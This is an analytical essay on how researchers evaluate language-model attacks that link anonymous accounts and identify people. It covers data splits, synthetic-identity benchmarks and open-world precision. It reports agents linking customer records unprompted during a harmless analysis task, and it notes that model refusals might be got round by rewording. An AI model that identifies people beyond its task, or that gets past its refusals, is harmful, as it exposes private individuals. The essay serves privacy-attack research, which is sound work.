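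Topic and setting can strongly affect methods that identify authors by writing style. Wang (2023), in *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*, says these methods can be expected to work when, among other conditions, the compared texts roughly match in genre, in register (such as how formal they are) and in how the author entered them. Two halves of one account meet that condition almost automatically. Real cases seldom do. *The Importance of Suppressing Domain Style in Authorship Analysis* (2020) reports that forensic linguists hardly ever see a disputed text from the same domain as the writing samples available for comparison. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) cites an experiment in which a classifier based on three-character sequences fell from 100% to 44.6% when the experimenters swapped the domains of the training and test texts. Much of the classifier's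 earlier success had come from recognizing subject matter.

People also write in more than one style. *Consistent yet Contextual* (Yadav, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) modelled 40,000 authors from Reddit, mailing lists, Wikipedia and novels. The best description used a single style for 21% of them, two to four styles for 61%, and five or more for 18%. Splitting such a person's posts at random puts the same mixture of styles in both halves, whereas someone who keeps one style for a professional account and another for an anonymous one shows only part of that mixture in each. Lermen and colleagues' method relies mostly on what people say rather than how they say it, so these figures don't directly predict its recall, but topics can divide between accounts in the same way.

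Lermen and colleagues accept that such biases may inflate recall. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real attacks, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often on an ordinary profile. Even if they are right, precision would fall along with recall. In the time split, 67.3% recall at 90% precision means about 3,365 correct guesses and 374 wrong ones. If real pairs of accounts were half as recognisable and the number of wrong guesses stayed the same, correct guesses would fall to about 1,680 and precision to 82%. At the 99% threshold, the same change would lower precision by only about one percentage point, which is a good reason to prefer results at very high precision.

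### A warning from membership inference

Researchers in a neighbouring field, membership inference, have already had to discard results because of how evaluators split their data. Membership inference means testing whether a particular text was in a model's training data, usually by examining how the model responds to it. To evaluate such a test, researchers need some texts that were in the training data (members) and some that weren't (non-members). When a model's training data was undisclosed, they often relied on dates, treating texts from before the model's training as members and later texts as non-members.

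Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested eight such datasets with "blind" methods, which never consult the model. (Tramèr also worked on the Reddit splits.) In one dataset, WikiMIA, the members are Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 and the non-members are pages on events after the start of 2023. With 5% of non-members wrongly flagged, the best published attack found 43.2% of the members, a rule that only checked whether the latest date in the text fell before 2023 found 52.3%, and a simple classifier that looked at which words appeared found 94.7%. Blind methods beat the published attacks on all eight datasets, though on some only narrowly.

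Narrowing the date gap between members and non-members did not fully solve the problem. In one dataset, the members were research preprints from February 2023 and the non-members were preprints from March. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", which came out that month, or a file label from a conference whose deadline fell on March 8. A blind method still did slightly better than the best attack, although both were weak. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) cites several studies in which existing attacks became largely ineffective once the differences between members and non-members were removed. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports that most of the newer benchmarks it covers still have severe differences of this kind.

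The parallel with account splits is imperfect. In WikiMIA, the date practically gives the answer, because the older texts are the members. In the Reddit time split, every candidate is the later half of somebody's history, so lateness doesn't favour the right one. But timestamps can still narrow the search, because each person's history is cut at a different date. If a woman's query half stops in March 2018, her candidate half starts about a year later, while other people's may start in any of several years. If the start dates of the 10,000 candidate halves were spread evenly over a decade, about 38 would fall in any given fortnight, so a program that looked only at timestamps could shrink the pool to a few dozen.

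Lermen and colleagues' matching model worked from lists of lasting traits, so it probably gained little from this. A system that reads the raw comments could gain more, because people mention elections, new games and the price of petrol, which can show when they were writing. Splitting every history on the same date would remove this clue.

### Checks for a split

The easiest way to check a split is to run methods on it that are so simple they ought to fail. Almishari, Kaafar and colleagues (*Are 140 Characters Enough?*, 2014) took 8,262 prolific Twitter accounts, shuffled each one's tweets, held out 100 per account and tried to match them to the remaining tweets. Counting how often each of the 26 letters appeared ranked the right account first 74% of the time, and counting pairs of letters did so 95% of the time. Shuffling puts tweets from the same afternoon, with the same names and hashtags,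 on both sides of the split. A language model that scored 95% on that split would only match what counting letter pairs achieves.

A simple baseline can legitimately do well in deanonymization, because an attacker might also use clues such as a rare forum or a favourite hashtag. In membership inference, any success without the model is illegitimate, so a blind method should do no better than chance. When a deanonymization baseline does well, the evaluator has to ask whether someone with a secret account would leave the same clues.

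The baseline also has to be strong enough to reveal whether the test is easy. In the time split, the classical method scored 0.4%, but it adds a weight for every forum two halves share and subtracts nothing for forums that only one half uses, so it favours accounts that post in many forums. A version that corrected for this might do much better. Until someone tries one, the 0.4% is weak evidence that shared forums don't make the halves easy to match.

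Varying the time gap between the two accounts helps separate lasting traits from passing ones. Lermen and colleagues used one year throughout, but an evaluator could run the same method with gaps of a week, a year and three years. A sharp drop in performance after the first few weeks would suggest that the method had been matching shared events, while a slow decline would suggest that it relies on things like a profession or a home town. Some decline is expected because Yadav and colleagues found that people's writing style drifts over time in most settings.

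Splitting by topic comes closest to what a careful person does. One account could hold all of someone's posts on films and games, and the other everything on health and family. The film test split posts by forum, not by topic, and required the two accounts to have a film in common. A strict topic split may be too harsh, because real people slip and mention their city in both accounts. Reporting recall for both kinds of split would at least give a range.

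All of these checks still use a single account. Almishari and colleagues conceded that critics could call their splits too artificial, so they searched the web for people known to run several Twitter accounts. They found 14 people with 41 accounts in total, mixed those accounts in with the thousands of others, and reported that their method could link them too. This is evidence that the split results weren't purely an artefact, but it is weak. Even a perfect score on 14 people would be compatible with a true success rate a little under 80%, and these people weren't hiding the connection, since they had revealed their accounts publicly.

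Such pairs would be more informative if the evaluator tested each person twice, first by matching two halves of one account and then by matching that account to the person's other one. Both tests would use the same method, the same pool and about the same amount of text. Because the people are also the same, the difference in recall would estimate how much easier it is to match two halves of an account than two separate accounts run by the same person.

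## Planting identities in invented text

Disclosed links and split histories both start from text that real people wrote. An evaluator can instead choose an identity, have a language model write text containing clues to it, and test whether other models can recover that identity. Nobody has to reveal a second account, and the evaluator can decide how many clues to include and how obvious to make them.

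The planted identity may be invented or real. An invented nurse has no employer or web page for an attacker to find, but every fact about her is in the evaluator's file. If the evaluator instead writes a real nurse into an invented interview, the attacker can look for her online. The evaluator still knows whom the interview is about, but has less control over what models' training data and the web contain about her.

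### Inventing people to replace guessed labels

Both approaches avoid a weakness of the labels that Staab and colleagues made by reading real Reddit profiles. The researchers rated their certainty about each label from 1 to 5 and discarded those below 3, which cut 1,184 labels to 1,066. This probably removed errors, but it also removed the ambiguous cases, where a model is most likely to go wrong. The researchers also couldn't use the ratings to check whether the labels they felt sure of were true.

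Some of the same researchers then built SynthPAI, a set of invented Reddit users described in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 created 300 people, each with an age, sex, income, location, birthplace, education, occupation and relationship status, and a matching writing style. Language models then wrote 7,823 comments as these people in 103 discussion threads, with instructions to let each person's background show without stating it outright.

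The profile gives the right answer, but the comments may contain no evidence for it. A model playing a nurse from Lisbon may never hint at Lisbon. GPT-4 therefore tagged each comment with the attributes a reader could infer from it, and a human reviewer corrected the tags. Yukhymenko and colleagues combined the tags for each person and kept only those that matched the profile. That left 1,110 of a possible 2,400 labels (300 people with eight attributes each).

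Before this last step, the human labels matched the profiles 83% of the time, so when careful readers thought the comments revealed an attribute, they were wrong about one time in six. Staab and colleagues had no profiles to check their labels against, and those labels may contain errors at a similar rate. A drawback of the filter is that a model gets no credit for noticing a clue the reviewer missed, because an attribute stays in the test only if the reviewer got it right.

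The researchers tested 18 models on SynthPAI, and GPT-4 was the most accurate at 76%. Accuracy was about 10% lower than on the real profiles, but the models ranked in the same order. SynthPAI is therefore good evidence of which models infer more, but weaker evidence of how often they would succeed on real people.

### One pair of tables from InferLink

SynthPAI tests whether a model can infer attributes such as age and city. InferLink, a benchmark by Ko and colleagues, tests the next step, which is identifying the person. Each instance has two invented tables of ten records, one with identified customers or staff and one with anonymous records. Exactly one person appears in both tables.

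In one instance, a shop holds a purchase history and a log of anonymous product reviews. The table below uses InferLink's layout with made-up values. It shows the two records of the person who appears in both datasets, with only one of the four features unique to each dataset.

| Feature | Purchase history, customer CUST-2847 | Review log, anonymous record |
|---|---|---|
| Main product category (broad) | Kitchen | Kitchen |
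| Region (broad) | North-west | North-west |
| Years as a customer (broad) | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| Refunds in the past year (rare) | 11 | 11 |
| Orders changed after payment (rare) | 6 | 6 |
| Total spending | $4,310 | Not recorded |
| Reviews posted | Not recorded | 57 |

Several people in each table might buy kitchen goods in the north-west, so the three broad features only reduce the number of possible matches. The two rare features identify a single record. None of the five is a name or an account number, and Ko and colleagues discarded any scenario in which the tables shared a direct identifier.

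They gave the agents the same tables with three different requests. The harmless request was to check whether customers who engage with reviews also spend more. The second was to find any customer who appeared in both files. In the third, the user said they suspected CUST-2847 of posting anonymous reviews and asked the agent to find that customer's anonymous record. Of the 60 pairs of tables, 20 had clues about personal habits, 20 had clues about times and places, and 20 had a mixture. Three requests for each pair made 180 instances. The table shows the share of instances in which the agent identified the shared person at any point in the conversation.

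| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone who is in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a named customer | 72% | 85% | 98% |

GPT-5 linked the records in 13% of cases during harmless analysis and in 85% when asked to, so the lower rate is a poor measure of its ability. Claude usually made the link without being asked. Identifying the one shared customer added little to the analysis, because a single customer isn't enough to tell whether reviewing and spending are related.

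The two explicit requests differ in difficulty. An agent guessing at random would pick the right pair of records one time in 100 for the second request, but one time in ten for the third, because it already has one of the records. This may account for some of o4-mini's improvement from 48% to 72%. When the clues were times and places, GPT-5's success fell from 90% to 65% once the request named a customer, because it refused a quarter of those requests. An evaluator interested in ability should count refusals separately, since someone might get around them by rewording the request.

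Ko and colleagues acknowledge that InferLink is simplified. Every instance has one match and a fixed layout, and they leave near-duplicates (different people with very similar records) to future work. In a table of ten customers, only one may have 11 refunds, but a shop with a million customers probably has many who do.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026) created a population that includes such lookalikes in *ProfileFoundry*. Their 100,000 invented adults live in linked households, so relatives can share a surname and an address. Some strangers also share a name and a city of birth. In a pilot test called MatchDesk, a model compares a customer's file with a record from a security alert and classifies the pair as a match, a non-match, or a case for a human to decide. The researchers shortened some people's histories so that the records no longer contained enough evidence to tell. The correct answer in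 those cases was to refer the decision to a human, even though the researchers knew whether both records belonged to the same person.

The three models tested were right 95–100% of the time when the evidence was complete. On 160 pairs with too little evidence, Grok 4.3 wrongly declared a match in 0.6% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 7.5% and Kimi K2.6 in 38.1%. Some of GPT-5.4's caution was indiscriminate, since it also declined to decide in 80% of 40 cases where the history had gaps but still contained enough evidence. Kimi declined in none of those. InferLink could not have revealed this difference, because its tables always contain enough evidence for a match.

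### Writing real people into invented interviews

While these tests all supply the records to compare, testing whether an agent can start from a text and find its subject on the web requires a real subject. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, therefore wrote real people into invented interviews. They began with r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people introduce themselves and answer questions, and collected the web pages that posters had linked to. They kept 822 people who had at least one working page with usable details, and used a language model to list each person's attributes.

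GPT-5.4-mini then wrote an interview with each person about using AI at work. The format came from the real interviews Anthropic had published, and every invented interview had the same eight core questions. The model had to keep the person's real occupation but describe employers and publications instead of naming them. Two other models checked for exposed identifiers and contradictions, and humans reviewed every interview that either model flagged.

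The reviewers' redaction rules resemble those of Lermen and colleagues. The reviewers removed a company's name if the speaker had founded it, but could keep it if the speaker only worked there. They also removed the title of any film the speaker had directed. They were stricter about other people, deleting every personal name.

Wen and Li told the attacking models to identify the interviewee and let most of them run up to ten web searches per interview. The researchers blocked all results from r/IAmA, where a model could have found the person's own introduction. Of 15 combinations of model and settings, the best five identified 47.0–48.3% of the 822 people. Finding the right page was the main obstacle. No combination retrieved a result naming the person for more than 53.3% of the interviews, but when such a result appeared, the models identified the person 91.2% of the time.

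The scoring was fairly generous. A model could propose several people, and the response counted as correct if any of them was right. The names a model was confident about were much more reliable than its full set of guesses. The program that compared names also tolerated misspellings, so even "Michelle Brown" would count as correct for Michael Brown. Few wrong candidates will both fit the interview and have nearly the right name, so this tolerance probably made little difference.

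A more important limitation is that Wen and Li took the interview details from web pages, which blocking r/IAmA did not block. Nearly every interview therefore had a matching page online. A real interviewee describes her job from memory, and there may be nothing online that corresponds to what she says. Wen and Li warn that their figures are not an estimate for the general population, since their subjects all disclosed details that also appear on the public internet. The sample included 128 journalists, 121 filmmakers and 101 chief executives or founders, many of whom would want strangers to be able to find them.

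### Sounding real and being as identifiable as a real person

Tests of both SynthPAI and AgentDoxx suggest that their text seems human. For AgentDoxx, Wen and Li showed 30 people a mixture of 50 invented interviews and 50 of Anthropic's real ones, with three people judging each interview. The judges were right 49.3% of the time, which is about chance. They thought 70% of the invented interviews and 69% of the real ones were real. In the equivalent test of SynthPAI, judges classified 51.9% of single comments correctly, and thought a human had written 79% of the invented comments and 83% of the real ones.

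These tests rule out the possibility that the invented text was stilted or oddly phrased, which might have changed how attackers behaved and would have made the results hard to apply to real writing. But the judges had to decide who wrote a passage, and weren't asked how much it revealed about the writer. Suppose one interview mentions a film critic in Canada, and another mentions a film critic in Canada who used to be a vet and runs a festival of silent comedies. Both could sound human, but the second critic is far easier to trace.

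Synthetic text can differ from real text in which identifiers it contains and how often they repeat. *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification* (2026) compares real veterinary notes with synthetic ones. The synthetic notes were shorter, with a median of 231 characters against 333, and mentioned relatively few times and places. Every synthetic note with identifying information contained a person's name, while about a quarter of the real ones had only other identifiers, such as dates. Real notes sometimes repeated an identifier, but synthetic notes never did. This matters because a redaction tool that catches a name once may miss it the second time.

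SynthPAI differs from real accounts most clearly in volume. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, used it alongside 250 active Reddit accounts. An invented user had 26 comments averaging 19 words, or about 500 words in total. A real one had 857 posts and comments averaging 42 words, or about 36,000. The researchers chose active users, so typical accounts would be shorter. An attacker working on one of these real accounts would have about 70 times as much text to search for a slip, but also much more irrelevant material to read.

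How the generating model expresses a fact can matter as much as whether the fact is included. In the redaction benchmark by Krčo and colleagues, the attacker re-identified everyone from unredacted text that stated their details plainly, but only 32% when the text implied them. The implied versions left out phone numbers and other direct identifiers, but the researchers had picked people whose five remaining details were enough to single them out, so the attacker failed mainly because it could not infer those details. An evaluator could therefore change a score substantially just by changing the instructions for writing the text.

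AgentDoxx called for invented interviews that included as many of the person's attributes as possible while keeping the conversation natural. On average, the interviews stated 30.8% of the attributes on a person's list, hinted at 21.6% and left out 47.6%. A real interviewee has no such goal and may try to reveal as little as she can, but she might also mention an odd detail that no web page records and no model would invent. It is therefore hard to say whether the invented interviews reveal more than real ones overall, though the goal of including as much as possible suggests that they do.

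The model's choices also complicate comparisons between occupations. Counting only confident answers, the attackers identified an average of 51% of professors and 6% of actors across the 15 combinations. Wen and Li attribute the gap to how distinctive people's professional details are and how easy they are to find online, since a professor's publications point to one person while an actor shares credits with a large cast. Their explanation is plausible, but the interviews with actors also contained only about 25% of the attributes on their lists, compared with 44% for journalists. A journalist discussing AI at work has more reason to mention her specialism than an actor has to mention his films, so the choice of topic may partly explain why actors seemed harder to identify.

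Wen and Li also searched for the people behind 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews and found matches that passed their checks for only 3.4%, far below 48%, although readers couldn't tell the real interviews from the invented ones. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the real interviews have no answer key, many of the interviewees may have little online presence, and the attacks used different models. But the gap is a good reason not to take passing the realism test as evidence that the 48% would hold for real interviews.

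A more relevant test would ask readers to list every detail that narrows down who is speaking, in both real and invented texts, and then estimate how many people share each one. Another would give the attacker versions of the same interview with two, five or ten clues. If an evaluator reported recall for each version, readers could look up the figure for the version closest to the kind of text they were worried about. *SopriBench*, a benchmark of invented social media users from *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026), would be easy to adapt in this way because its designers plan the clues before a model writes the posts. Its users currently reveal an average of 15.6 attributes in ten posts, which seems like a lot for people who aren't trying to identify themselves.

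### Answers the model already knew

With search turned off, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash still identified 15–28% of the interviewees in AgentDoxx, and the older GPT-4.1 Mini identified 2.8%. Wen and Li had blocked r/IAmA posts from the search results, but the models had presumably learned about these people during training, possibly from the same posts, and an evaluator can't filter out that knowledge.

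The record of a model's searches helps distinguish people it remembered from people it found by searching. If a model searches for a person's name before any result has shown it, the name must have come from the model itself. Kimi K3 did this, or first used the name in the same round of searches that returned it, for 184 of the people it identified. When Wen and Li reran the interviews without search, Kimi K3 still got 81% of these people right, compared with 25% of those whose names it had used only after seeing them in a result. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 80% and 18%.

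Whether remembered answers should count depends on whom the evaluator is worried about. An attacker trying to unmask a well-known filmmaker would benefit from everything the model remembers, so excluding it would understate the danger. Du and colleagues took this view in a test on public figures' tweets. They masked names and places, and their system built a profile from what remained. They then told GPT-4 that the profile belonged to a well-known person. GPT-4 named the right person up to 95% of the time, depending on which model had built the profile. But a model will remember hardly anything about an ordinary nurse, so these results are of little use for estimating the risk to her. Reporting results with and without search, as Wen and Li did for four models, lets readers judge both cases.

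A model can't have learned about a customer invented last week, so when it links her two records, it must be using the evidence it was given. However, the evaluator has to keep the answers out of future training data. SynthPAI has been public since 2024, and newer models may have seen its profiles. Du and colleagues report that their system, running on GPT-5, inferred attributes from SynthPAI with 79–98% accuracy. Some of that accuracy could come from having seen the data, though the system also did well with older models. Evaluators can avoid this problem by generating new people, which is much easier than finding new volunteers.

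### What invented people cannot test

An agent that searches the real web for an invented nurse will find either nothing or a real nurse who happens to resemble her. Finding a real nurse is a wrong answer and also puts other people at risk. Selvam and Ghosh compared their 100,000 invented adults with about 684,000 people in Wikidata, a public database, and found 342 possible matches on name and either birth year or birth city. They could not check for resemblance to people who aren't notable, because no suitable register exists and building one would threaten privacy.

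Krčo and colleagues based their invented people on US census data, so they could estimate how many real Americans each text would fit. They criticise earlier synthetic datasets, including SynthPAI, for lacking realistic combinations of attributes. A female chief executive aged 30 is easier to single out than a male one aged 50, but a benchmark that only counts recovered attributes scores them the same. The estimate shows whether someone could be singled out in principle, but not whether an attacker would find the records needed to name them.

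*What Your Posts Reveal* puts its invented users in real public places. An agent can then use maps and web search to work out where a photograph was taken, and the evaluator can check the answer, even though there is no real person to find.

A more ambitious option is to invent the web as well. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) describes a small artificial internet with its own search engine, in which the evaluator knows which articles are true. It tests whether agents notice that a top-ranked article is false, but an evaluator could fill a similar one with staff pages, local news and old forum posts about invented people. The test would then include searching, and the agent could not rely on memory. But the difficulty would depend on how many pages and lookalikes the evaluator wrote, and nobody knows how many would make it as hard to search as the real web. *The Synthetic Web* presents its artificial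 internet as a complement to tests on the real web, not a replacement.

Researchers currently need real people to test whether an agent can identify someone from a text by searching the real web, and this limits what they can share. Wen and Li's interviews attribute opinions about AI to people who never expressed them, and the answer key identifies those people. Wen and Li have released neither the interviews nor the key, and are designing a service that would let other researchers run tests under controlled access. Yukhymenko and colleagues could publish all of SynthPAI, so anyone can check its labels for mistakes.

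## Closed-world scores and open-world claims

Each of the 822 interviews that Wen and Li wrote has a real subject with a web page, so an agent that offers a name always has a chance of being right. The same is true of nearly all the other tests so far. But someone trying to unmask real anonymous accounts may target a writer who has no LinkedIn profile, no second account and no web page that mentions her, and then every name the attacker offers is wrong.

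In a closed world, every query has its match in a fixed pool. The open world differs in three ways. The pool is larger, so more people in it resemble the person the attacker wants. The match rate, p, falls below 100%. Nobody has a list of who is in the pool, so after a failed search the attacker can't tell whether the method was too weak or the person wasn't there.

A test can change one of these and leave the others alone.

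| Test | Candidate pool | Match rate | Is there a list of candidates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 89,000 accounts | 100% | Yes |
| Reddit histories split by time | 10,000 half-histories | 100% | Yes |
| The same, with unmatched queries added | 10,000 half-histories | 50%, recalculated for other rates | Yes |
| Hacker News users, web search | The web | 100% | No |
| AgentDoxx interviews, web search | The web | 100% | No |
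| A real search for an anonymous writer | The web | Unknown | No |

In a conference abstract, Lermen and colleagues describe their web-search tests as "fully open-world". The pool was the whole web, but all 338 Hacker News users had a LinkedIn page, so the match rate was still 100%. The agent's 90% precision on those users doesn't measure how often it would name somebody when there was nobody to find.

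### An older example from Victorian magazines

Researchers who attribute texts to authors have long separated the two settings, which they call closed-set and open-set attribution.

Badirli, Borgo Ton and colleagues (2019), in *Open Set Authorship Attribution toward Demystifying Victorian Periodicals*, measured the difference on nineteenth-century novelists. They trained a separate classifier for each of 36 writers, based only on how often the writer used the thousand most common words. Each classifier accepts or rejects a passage. If several accept it, the program assigns it to the writer whose classifier has the highest confidence. If none accepts it, the program labels the author unknown.

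On passages of 100 sentences, all by the 36 novelists, the program had an F1 score (a kind of average of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.98. When the researchers added passages by five other novelists, the score for the original 36 fell to 0.91. The program attributed 71 of the 365 added passages to one of the 36 novelists, an error rate of 19%, but this barely affected the overall score because the added passages made up only 3.9% of the 9,314 total. It also labelled 569 passages by the 36 novelists as unknown, so only 34% of its "unknown" labels were correct.

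The researchers then tested the program on 27 essays that had appeared under pseudonyms in a magazine of the 1830s. They took the correct answers from the Wellesley Index, a reference work that identifies contributors from letters, publishers' account books and similar records. Six of the essays were by novelists among the program's candidate authors, and 21 were by other people.

Three of the six were by Charles Dickens. If the program had been forced to choose one of its 36 novelists, it would have got all three right, but with the option of "unknown" it rejected two of them. It also rejected an essay by William Thackeray and one by George Reynolds. Of the 21 essays by outsiders, it correctly rejected 18 and credited three to novelists who hadn't written them. It named an author five times and was right twice, a precision of 0.40. Twenty-seven essays are too few to estimate that figure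 precisely, but the drop from 0.98 is unlikely to be due to chance.

Doubling the vocabulary to 2,000 words raised the score from 0.91 to 0.95 and recovered the Thackeray essay. In the closed test, even 5,000 words had raised the score only from 0.98 to 0.99. An evaluator who ran only the closed test would have concluded that the extra words hardly mattered.

Some of the program's mistakes involved outsiders who resembled one of the candidates. Every passage it wrongly credited to Charlotte Brontë came from *Wuthering Heights*, by her sister Emily, an outsider. It also credited a sea story by Edward Howard to Frederick Marryat, who had been Howard's captain in the navy and later his editor. Such outsiders are much harder to reject than others, so the error rate depends on which outsiders the evaluator includes.

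Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues (2017), in *Git Blame Who?*, encountered this problem with computer code. Their program attributed short fragments to one of 15 programmers and gave each attribution a confidence score. In a first trial with outsiders' code, the score never rose above 23%, so a low threshold would have excluded every outsider. The researchers then split the 15 programmers into three groups of five and treated each group in turn as outsiders, with the other ten as suspects. The best threshold was then 60% or 70%, depending on which errors mattered more. At 60%, the program kept 43% of its correct attributions, and 61% of everything it kept was correct. The researchers concluded that the first result probably depended on who happened to be in each group. If they had stopped after the first trial, they would have recommended a threshold that let many outsiders through.

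### How precision depends on the match rate

Suppose an attacker runs N queries, of which a share p have a match in the pool. At any given confidence threshold, three rates describe what the system does:

- **TPR**, the true positive rate, is the share of queries with a match for which the system gives the right answer. It is the same thing as recall.
- **FMR**, the false match rate, is the share of queries with a match for which the system gives a wrong answer.
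- **FPIR**, the false positive identification rate, is the share of queries without a match for which the system gives any answer at all.

There are N·p queries with a match, so the system gives N·p·TPR right answers and N·p·FMR wrong ones. The other N·(1 − p) queries add N·(1 − p)·FPIR wrong answers. Precision is the number of right answers divided by the number of all answers, and N cancels:

Precision(p) = p·TPR / (p·TPR + p·FMR + (1 − p)·FPIR).

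Lermen and colleagues derive this formula in their appendix. TPR and FMR depend only on queries with a match, and FPIR depends only on queries without one, so an evaluator can measure all three on any convenient mixture of queries and then calculate precision for any other match rate.

The table shows what a system would do with a million queries if it found half the people who can be found (TPR = 0.5), named the wrong person for 2% of them (FMR = 0.02), and named somebody for 1% of the people who can't be found (FPIR = 0.01).

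| Match rate p | Right answers | Wrong, match exists | Wrong, no match exists | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 50,000 | 2,000 | 9,000 | 82% |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 200 | 9,900 | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 2 | 9,999 | 0.5% |

In every row, the system has 50% recall and abstains on 99% of the people who can't be found. Precision falls sharply only because the people who can't be found come to outnumber those who can. Similarly, most positive results from a good screening test for a very rare disease are false alarms.

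An FPIR of 1% is already strict by the standards of some research on text. Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, report results at FPIRs from 10% to 50% on an authorship benchmark they built with 100 known and 100 unknown authors. Those rates suit their purpose, which is to test whether a system can estimate when it is likely to be wrong. But at an FPIR of 10%, even a system that recognised every known author would have a precision of about 9% if only one text in a hundred was by a known author.

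The formula also gives a rough idea of how far the 90% precision on Hacker News users might fall if some people had no page to find. When the web-search agent failed to find the right person, it named someone else 25 times and abstained 86 times, so it gave a wrong name in about 23% of its failures. Queries about people with no page probably resemble those failures more than they resemble the average query. If the agent also named someone for 23% of these people, and only one person in ten could be found, its precision would be about 24%. The 23% is a guess, since nobody has run the agent on people who can't be found. The agent's false match rate of 7% would be a poor substitute, because it is low partly due to the agent usually finding the right person, which left fewer chances to name a wrong one.

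### One match in 10,000

For the Reddit histories split by time, Lermen and colleagues did measure what happens when a query has no match. They added 5,000 queries whose other half was missing from the pool and calculated recall at 90% precision for a range of match rates, both for embedding search alone and for search followed by a model's choice among the 15 closest candidates. They left out their strongest method, which ranks proposed matches against each other, because its result for one query depends on the other queries and the rates can't be separated.

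Recall fell as matches became rarer but levelled off at about 9%, even when only one query in 10,000 had a match. The researchers call this surprising and infer that such attacks could still find some identifiable people in a crowd where almost nobody can be identified.

The calculation that follows is not in their paper. Put a precision of 0.9, a TPR of 0.09 and a match rate of 0.0001 into the formula, and assume generously that FMR is zero:

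0.9 = 0.000009 / (0.000009 + 0.9999 × FPIR).

This gives an FPIR of about 0.000001, or one wrong answer for every million people who can't be found. But the test had only about 5,000 such people, so a single error would have meant a rate of about one in 5,000. At that rate, even a system with perfect recall would reach only 33% precision when one query in 10,000 has a match. The 9% must therefore come from a threshold at which the system gave no answers to the unmatched queries.

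This also explains why recall levels off. Once the measured FPIR is zero, the last term in the formula disappears and p cancels out, so the formula would give the same 9% for one match in ten billion.

Seeing no errors in 5,000 queries is compatible with very different true error rates. The table shows three such rates and the results each would give for a million queries, of which 100 have a match.

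| True FPIR | Chance of no errors in 5,000 | Right answers | Wrong answers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.5% | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 37% | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| 0.06% | 5% | 9 | 600 | 1.5% |

The last row is the usual 95% upper limit, and the row above it is a more natural best guess. If the threshold was set just above the highest-scoring of the 5,000 unmatched queries, as seems likely, a new unmatched query would have about a one in 5,000 chance of scoring higher. The true rate could be one in a million, but the data provide no evidence for that over one in 5,000.

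The 9% recall still means that about one matched person in eleven scored higher than every unmatched person in the test. With the upper limit of 0.06% on the false-positive rate, this recall supports 90% precision if at least about 6% of queries have a match. If only one query in 10,000 had a match, supporting 90% precision at the same recall would take about three million unmatched queries without a false positive.

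Lermen and colleagues' appendix doesn't address this problem. It has the derivation and further curves for 99% precision, but no confidence interval or upper limit for FPIR. In the main text, they do warn that the measure has "high variance" when matches are rare, and say that the many reruns needed for accurate estimates would be too expensive. Rerunning the attack on the same people would average out the randomness in the model's choices, but it wouldn't add the unmatched people the estimate lacks. The appendix also gives a reason for caution, because ranking all 10,000 queries by their similarity to the closest candidate separated people with a match from people without one barely better than chance.

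Researchers could double the number of unmatched queries without collecting new data by deleting the other half of each matched Reddit user's data from the pool and rerunning the attack, as Narayanan and Shmatikov did with Netflix records. But this would only lower the upper limit to about 0.03%, which is still 300 times too high.

### Larger pools

Pool size is easier to study, because an evaluator can remove people from a large pool. Lermen and colleagues did this with the 89,000 Hacker News accounts, always keeping the correct match in the pool. The table gives recall at 90% precision.

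| Candidates | Search, then GPT-5.2 | Embedding search alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 30,000 | 59.0% | 35.1% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
| 10 million (extrapolated) | 36.2% | 0% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 27.4% | 0% |

The fuller method holds up well within the measured range. Its score falls by 13 percentage points when the number of candidates grows from 1,000 to 89,000, while the score for embedding search falls by 21.

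For the extrapolated rows, the researchers fitted a straight line to recall against the logarithm of the pool size N. For the fuller method the line is

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N),

so each tenfold increase in the pool costs about nine points. The line passes within four points of all six measurements. The line for embedding search is a worse fit, missing two of the measurements by about six points, and it falls below zero before 10 million candidates, which is why the table has zeros there. Real recall can't be negative, so at some point that line has to bend.

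The figure of 27.4% at 100 million depends on the other line staying straight up to a pool more than 1,000 times larger than the biggest one tested, and on the added people being like active Hacker News users. Most people in a pool of 100 million wouldn't be programmers, and a model could easily rule many of them out, so the extrapolation may be too pessimistic in this respect.

The shortlist has the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 receives only the 100 accounts that the embedding search ranks closest. As the pool grows, more lookalikes rank above the right account, so it misses the shortlist more often. An attacker could lengthen the shortlist, but keeping it at the same share of the pool would mean reading about 112,000 accounts for each target instead of 100.

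Recall falls faster with pool size on the Reddit time split. There the researchers used pools of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates and extrapolated to about 35% recall at a million, again at 90% precision. Recall was 67% at 10,000, so the extrapolation implies a loss of about 16 points for each tenfold increase, nearly twice the loss on Hacker News. The researchers describe this extrapolation as coarse and say that readers should allow large margins of error. The difference between the two slopes supports their caution, because it shows that a slope measured on one set of people evidently doesn't carry over to another.

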